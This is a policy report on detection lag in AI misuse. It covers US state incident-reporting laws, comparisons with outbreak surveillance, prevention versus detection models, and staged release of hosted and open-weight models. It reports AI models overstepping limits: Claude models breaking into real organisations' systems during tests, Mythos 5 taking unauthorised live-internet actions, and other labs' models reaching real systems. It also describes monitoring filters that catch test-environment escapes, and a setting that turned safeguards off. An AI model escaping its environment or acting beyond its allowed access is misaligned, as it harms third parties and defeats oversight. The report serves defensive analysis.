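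New York's law has similar definitions, according to New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. That period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the Senate's *Reporting* (2026), so a company can't gain time just by putting off a formal conclusion. But under all of these laws, the period begins only after the developer has learned of the incident. The laws can shorten the action delay, but the detection lag still depends on how well the developer looks for incidents.

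The public will see little of what developers report, because both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymous summaries, every year from January 2027 in California and from January 2028 in New York. If California's first summary lists no critical safety incidents, that will be good news about catastrophes but no evidence about fraud. Members of the public can also submit reports through a portal, which Cal OES, California's emergency services office, describes on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The same definition of a critical safety incident applies to their reports.

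Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The same article gives New York's maximum fines as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 18 November, California's government released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These recommendations are not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also concluded that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

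### Would better criteria catch more?

Lowering the threshold would help with only some cases. Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and applied them to ten known incidents. Five called for a full response, two for a lesser alert, and three for no action. One of the three was a military use of AI, which existing rules exclude. Another was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. The third was OpenAI's failure to warn police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, which didn't qualify because the AI system was a possible way to detect the attacker, not a cause of the attack. Records based on these criteria would therefore leave out one of the best-documented failures to pass on a warning.

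The criteria worked well for single, severe events such as the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. They worked less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. If a fraud method takes $500 from each of three million people, the total loss is $1.5 billion, but each theft is far below California's threshold. European rules address this by requiring banks to combine related incidents that have the same cause. Gomez and colleagues included a similar rule, which led them to recommend a full response to the sexualised images that thousands of people had made with Grok. But the images didn't reach the required severity in any single category of harm, so another team might have reached a different decision.

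Gomez and colleagues identified three further weaknesses in current rules. Most duties begin only after someone has confirmed harm, and developers often can't see that harm. Some legal terms, such as "serious harm to a person's health", have no measure that a developer could apply to its own data. And some harms have no clear beginning or end, so they never count as an "incident". For these continuing harms, they suggest copying banks, which track their usual fraud losses and raise an alarm when losses rise above a set level. That could suit AI-assisted fraud too, but nobody has the reliable estimate of the normal level that it requires.

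This test can't measure how much misuse goes unreported, because all ten incidents were already public. It also leaves out the effect of incentives. Gomez and colleagues note that developers see most of the early signs of harm but have the least reason to report them. A company that searches harder will find more to report, so it may look worse than a careless one unless audits are mandatory or honest reporting is protected.

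### Outbreaks and AI misuse compared

Epidemiologists can estimate unseen infections because infections leave evidence even when nobody reports them. Mutations in a virus help to date its spread, researchers can test stored samples years later, and infected travellers help to indicate the size of the outbreak where they came from. The estimates still depend on assumptions, such as the detection probability for Wuhan.

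A provider's logs are the nearest equivalent to stored samples for AI misuse, but no provider appears to have published an estimate of total misuse based on a random sample of them. Experts could still guess, but Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. In the table, "no estimate" means nobody appears to have published one.

| | Outbreaks | Misuse of hosted AI models | Misuse of private copies of open-weight models |
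|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | 3 to 6 weeks for local spread of COVID-19 in Seattle; about 19 weeks for bird flu in American cattle | Weeks to months in a few published cases; **no estimate** of the typical lag | **No estimate** |
| Reporting rate | About 5% for COVID-19 in Wuhan in January 2020; about 10% to 33% for Ebola in Congo in mid-June 2026 | **No estimate** | **No estimate** |
| Hidden population | About 60,000 unrecorded infections in Wuhan by 19 January 2020, including people who had recovered | **No estimate** | **No estimate** |

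## How detection lag changes the best response to AI misuse

A provider that learns about misuse six months late can try to find the next campaign sooner or try to stop campaigns from starting. The better choice depends mainly on whether the misuse spreads and whether anyone can shorten the lag.

### Measures that wait for detection

Some measures can't begin until somebody notices the misuse. The most common is banning an account. A ban takes little effort and works immediately, as when Anthropic banned the accounts of the Chinese group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. But a determined user can come back, as the operator of the covert platform for virus researchers did within days.

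An updated filter can also stop people whom the provider hasn't identified. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic built a filter that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the filter blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For anything the filter recognises, the action delay is close to zero. Those break-ins were accidents, but a filter against deliberate misuse can work in the same way.

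While staff put the filter and other protections in place, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and it suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. The company does not say how many escapes the filter has since blocked, so the filter's benefit is harder to judge than the disruption.

Warning victims has fewer drawbacks. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so without the warning they would have had no reason to change their stolen login details. But a warning can't recover data that an intruder has already copied. Referring a user to the police can prevent harm that a ban can't, but it also produces false alarms. OpenAI loosened its criteria for referral after the Tumbler Ridge attack, and nobody appears to have published evidence on whether this has prevented any violence.

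### Measures that do not wait

Other measures work against misuse that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's public models, for example, have filters that block requests to write malware or attack software. The company said in July that these filters would have stopped the break-ins, which happened because testers use models without them. Anthropic also reported in September that its newest and most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, appeared in only one of the misuse cases it described, in which somebody was using a model's answers to train a copy of it.

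This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could choose only from those it had found. The newer models may also have had fewer users, or less time to attract misuse.

Safeguards also fail if some users can get around them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled the bioweapon filters for contractors who rated Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had this access from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors were responsible for vetting them, and Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even some of the people it worries about. The setting also turned off the records of suspicious conversations, so a later search for misuse would have to start from the raw transcripts.

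Better identity checks could make bans last longer. In the earlier example, 60% of banned users came back after each ban and ran an average of 2.5 campaigns each. If checks cut that share to 20%, the average would fall by half, to 1.25. But some legitimate users, such as dissidents, have good reasons not to show identification. The checks also may not stop someone using a hijacked account, because its owner has already passed them.

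A provider can also restrict a powerful model to people it trusts, including defenders who use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. Anthropic gives some partners access to Claude Mythos 5 without its usual hacking filters because they would obstruct security work. This creates its own risk. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

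The last option is to make targets harder to attack. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux project fixed more than 1,000 security flaws in one month. AI helps developers find these flaws faster, but every organisation that uses the software must then install the fixes. The Record reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems.

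Hardening doesn't depend on detecting misuse first, but it covers only the dangers that somebody has thought of. It can also take a lot of labour, even for a company with plenty of engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had finished by early summer. If all 150 engineers had spent two months on the work, it would have taken 25 years of labour. The company limited access to its models' weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But it overlooked the tests that outside firms ran, where the break-ins it disclosed in July took place.

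### What faster detection is worth

Suppose again that ten people a month start misusing a model on their own, and that nobody notices for six months. A provider could halve the number who start, perhaps with identity checks, or it could spend the same money on faster detection. The table shows how much faster detection would need to be to prevent as many campaigns as halving the number who start.

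| Pattern of misuse | Campaigns by month 6 | With half as many people starting | Faster detection with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spread | 60 | 30 | 3 months |
| Spread, doubling every six months | 87 | 43 | 2.5 months |
| Spread, doubling every month | 909 | 455 | 1 month |

If campaigns are unconnected, half of them start in the last three months before detection, so detection has to come three months sooner to prevent half. If they double every month, about half start in the last month, so detection one month sooner would prevent about half.

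Suppose that halving the number of people who start misusing a model would cost $3 million, and that each month of faster detection would cost $1.5 million. If misuse doubles every month, the provider should buy one month of faster detection, which prevents about as many campaigns as halving the number of people who start, for half the price. If the campaigns are unconnected, the same reduction would take three months of faster detection and cost $4.5 million, so halving the number of people who start is the better choice.

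A longer lag changes this comparison only if misuse spreads slowly or not at all. With a lag of 12 months instead of six, halving the number of people who start has the same effect as detecting misuse six months sooner if campaigns are unconnected, but still only about one month sooner if they double monthly. In practice, the first few months may also be the easiest to cut from a very long lag, especially if, as with the Claude break-ins, nobody has yet searched the records.

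Prevention is worth more if it stops people from copying each other than if it stops them from starting on their own. Suppose misuse doubles every month, and the provider halves the rate at which existing campaigns prompt new ones, perhaps by getting a popular set of instructions taken down. The total after six months falls from 909 to about 200. Detection would have to come two months sooner to match that, but only one month sooner to match halving the number of people who start on their own.

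All these figures assume that the response stops every campaign at the moment of detection. Any delay in acting adds to the lag, so removing a month of delay helps as much as removing a month of lag. When reviewers already know about a campaign but take weeks to act, hiring more of them may be the cheapest improvement.

Sometimes nobody can shorten the lag. For instance, a provider can't monitor private copies of an open-weight model, however much it spends on detection. It should spend that money on prevention instead, even if misuse is growing fast. Fast growth also makes prevention more valuable. Halving the number of people who start prevents 30 campaigns over six months if misuse doesn't spread, and about 455 if it doubles every month.

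When one event does all the harm, such as a caller with a cloned voice stealing $20 million from a company, faster detection can't undo it but may prevent a repeat. Suppose the chance of such a theft is 10%. If requiring staff to call back on a known number before any large payment halved that chance, the company would save an average of $1 million. If thieves try again 40% of the time and always succeed, detecting the first theft soon enough to stop the second would save an average of $8 million for each first theft.

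### The cost of broad measures

Tightening a filter affects everyone who uses the model, and the benefit depends on how much misuse there is to stop. In the earlier example, where one conversation in 100,000 was malicious, the filter caught 90 malicious conversations and wrongly flagged about 10,000 harmless ones. Suppose it blocked every conversation it flagged, and each wrongly blocked user lost $1 of time. The filter would then be worthwhile only if the malicious conversations it stopped would have done more than $111 of harm each, on average.

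If only one conversation in a million were malicious, that figure would rise to about $1,100. A filter that stopped frauds of $500 each would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. This is the strongest reason not to assume that a long lag means a huge hidden population. The best policy depends on how common misuse is, which nobody has measured, so a provider should first review a random sample of conversations.

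The size of the possible harm matters too. If a conversation could help someone make a biological weapon, blocking thousands of harmless requests may be justified even if real attempts are extremely rare. The blocking would mainly affect a small group of legitimate biologists, so it makes sense to verify who they are and exempt them, provided that the vetting is better than it was for Anthropic's contractors.

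False alarms can also lead reviewers to dismiss real warnings. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty tasks in its training system, human reviewers dismissed some warnings as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. A more sensitive filter won't shorten the detection lag if reviewers start to dismiss its warnings.

### After the first detection

A provider that discovers a new method of misuse should stop the campaign it has found and then estimate how many others there are. If each campaign has a 5% chance of being noticed, an average of 19 others will have gone unnoticed before the first is detected. The provider can quickly improve this starting estimate by searching its records for the same method.

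Suppose the search would catch 80% of similar campaigns, and it finds none. The expected number of missed campaigns then falls from 19 to about 0.2, because the search would almost certainly have found at least one if there had been many earlier campaigns. If the search would catch only 20%, finding none still lowers the expected number to about three. If the 80% search instead finds 12 campaigns, about three more probably remain.

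The original detection probability hardly affects these results. If it were 1% instead of 5%, the provider would initially expect 99 missed campaigns, but after a search that detects 80% of campaigns found nothing, it would expect only about 0.2. Nobody knows the detection probability for AI misuse, so this is a strong argument for searching before imposing broad restrictions. The provider does need to know what share of campaigns its search detects, which it can estimate by planting known examples in the records.

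A search also has to cover the right records, because it can't rule out misuse in those it leaves out. Anthropic's first search after OpenAI's disclosure in July missed the fourth break-in because it didn't include the relevant transcripts.

Keeping records for such a search reduces privacy, which is why some business customers choose a service that stores none of their conversations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that Anthropic began a public test of a compromise in November 2026, a system that flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. This should help when a criminal has stolen a customer's key, but it may help less when the customer is misusing the model.

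If the search finds more active campaigns than reviewers can handle, the provider is in the same position as a health department with too few contact tracers. It should consider measures that don't depend on finding each campaign, such as temporarily blocking the method for everyone. If the search finds only a few campaigns, the provider can deal with them one by one without restricting other users.

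The provider should also warn its competitors, because one company's accident is a good reason for others to check. When Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, it urged other companies to review their own tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer.

But early disclosure can also help attackers. People who hadn't thought of a new method may learn it from a detailed account, and the original group learns that it has been found. Providers can reduce this risk by first sharing details privately with competitors and victims, then publishing once a fix is in place. After the break-ins, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript but held back the others to protect the affected organisations.

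Private warnings reach only the people on the list, which is unlikely to include a small hospital that hackers might attack next or most people who run open-weight models. Every week before publication adds to the action delay for them. If they can protect themselves without knowing exactly how the method works, a provider can publish the advice at once and the details later.

### Hosted and open-weight models

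The NCSC's November 2026 post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* shows why the response has to differ between hosted and open-weight models. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were running ARTEX and similar agents on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Hackers had reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

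When attackers buy resold access to a hosted model, the provider can still look for accounts with unusual traffic, cancel stolen keys and block an attack method for all users, so faster detection is worthwhile. When attackers use an open model, the developer can do none of this and has to rely on the safeguards it added before release. A crackdown on resold access will probably push some buyers towards open models.

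Hardening targets works against both groups, so it is a good response when nobody knows how many attackers remain undetected. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks by following good security practice. For example, they could have removed forgotten keys and protected exposed systems without knowing which model the attackers used or how many attackers there were.

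The finding covers only attacks that the agency saw. The agency also noted that current tools are "noisy", meaning they make so many attempts that defenders can easily spot them. Quieter attackers may be using better methods, and future tools may be designed for stealth. For now, though, the noise means that targets can shorten the detection lag even when the model's developer can't, because an organisation that checks its own logs every day may notice an attack that no AI company could have seen.

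Organisations also won't necessarily adopt the practices that could have prevented attacks. Suppose that good practice stops 90% of attacks and half of all organisations adopt it. If attackers choose targets at random, the number of successful attacks falls by 45%. If they switch from protected organisations to unprotected ones, it may hardly fall at all. Good practice reliably protects a single organisation, but reducing the total requires most organisations to adopt it, including those with old systems and no security staff.

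Overreacting to warnings about AI-assisted attacks is risky, but so is waiting for clear evidence. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. By late September, software companies were fixing flaws at a record rate, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Someone could reasonably have called the warning exaggerated. Two months later, the NCSC reported a rise that had begun in September. Organisations that installed updates and removed old keys over the summer would have benefited even if the rise had never come, but an expensive ban on AI tools would have been much harder to justify.

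### Releasing AI when its harms appear late

Economists have studied the broader question of how fast a society should adopt a technology if it may learn only later that the technology is harmful. They disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that speeds up economic growth but may turn out to have many harmful uses. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster from these uses is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to appear. When it does, half of the industries that use the technology can't give it up. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as years pass without a disaster. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth.

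If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and that this damage is greater than its benefits. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

These timescales are only illustrative. The 20% figure is double the median risk of existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. The model also assumes that people learn about harm at the same rate however widely they use the technology. That may be true of dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory, but it is less plausible for fraud, which depends on how criminals and victims behave.

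Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. The model has two periods. Using the technology everywhere brings a benefit b in each period, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The technology is harmful with probability μ, and people value the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy using it.

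Suppose that people can stop using the technology once they discover harm. Adopting it everywhere at once then has an expected value of b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, because in the second period people keep it only if it is safe. This is positive when:

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

Gans's draft has d − δb in the denominator, but its expected value implies d + δb. If b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 39%. Without the chance to learn, the limit would be 25%. So it can be right to accept an expected loss at first to find out whether the technology is safe.

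People should be more careful with the technology if they can't stop using it. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, it is best to start by using it in about 69% of the economy rather than all of it. Gans also finds that a pessimist, who would otherwise reject the technology, may want to try it on a limited scale.

Releasing a hosted model is closer to the reversible case, because the provider can later restrict or withdraw it, although that can't undo harm to earlier victims. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Gans's argument therefore gives some support to releasing a hosted model widely and watching what happens, but much less to publishing its weights at the same time.

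Both models treat the absence of observed harm as evidence of safety, and detection lag weakens that evidence. In Gans's model, if everyone uses the technology and no harm appears in the first period, people can be certain that it is safe. Suppose instead that they have only a 10% chance of noticing harm in that period, because it is hard to see or takes too long to appear. Observing no harm then lowers the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%. Similarly, a one-month trial provides very little evidence about misuse that usually takes six months to detect.

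The same limit applies to a proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). The paper recommends that a regulator first decide whether an AI system needs a trial in a *sandbox*, a restricted setting, and then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. It shows that this can achieve the best outcome for society even when developers and regulators disagree about the risks, whereas a tax on expected harm can't. But criminals may not take part in the trial, or may wait until it is over, so a sandbox is better suited to finding faults than misuse.

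In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a model in which people can learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting. They recommend a limit on how fast its use can grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The limit lets a company go slower if it privately learns of a danger, but prevents one that cares too little about harm to others from going faster. They prove that such a limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how much it cares about that harm. If there are finitely many levels of use, it is also the only policy with this guarantee which the regulator will never have a reason to abandon later.

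The model assumes that nobody can scale the technology back and that the regulator can enforce the limit. It doesn't give a limit for any real AI system, but detection lag can serve as a rough guide. If a system's use doubles every month and misuse takes six months to detect, use will have grown 64-fold by the time anyone sees the first harm. If use can only double every six months, it will have grown twofold. Slower growth also gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before most attackers have the system. The downside is that legitimate users have to wait for a system that may turn out to be harmless.

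A developer can't publish weights gradually, because once one copy is public, everyone can get it. But it can offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after a period longer than the usual detection lag. This would reveal some kinds of misuse while the developer could still respond. It would probably miss the most careful misusers, who have good reason to wait for a copy that nobody can monitor. If an equally capable open model is already available, the delay would prevent very little misuse and would inconvenience researchers and businesses that need the weights.
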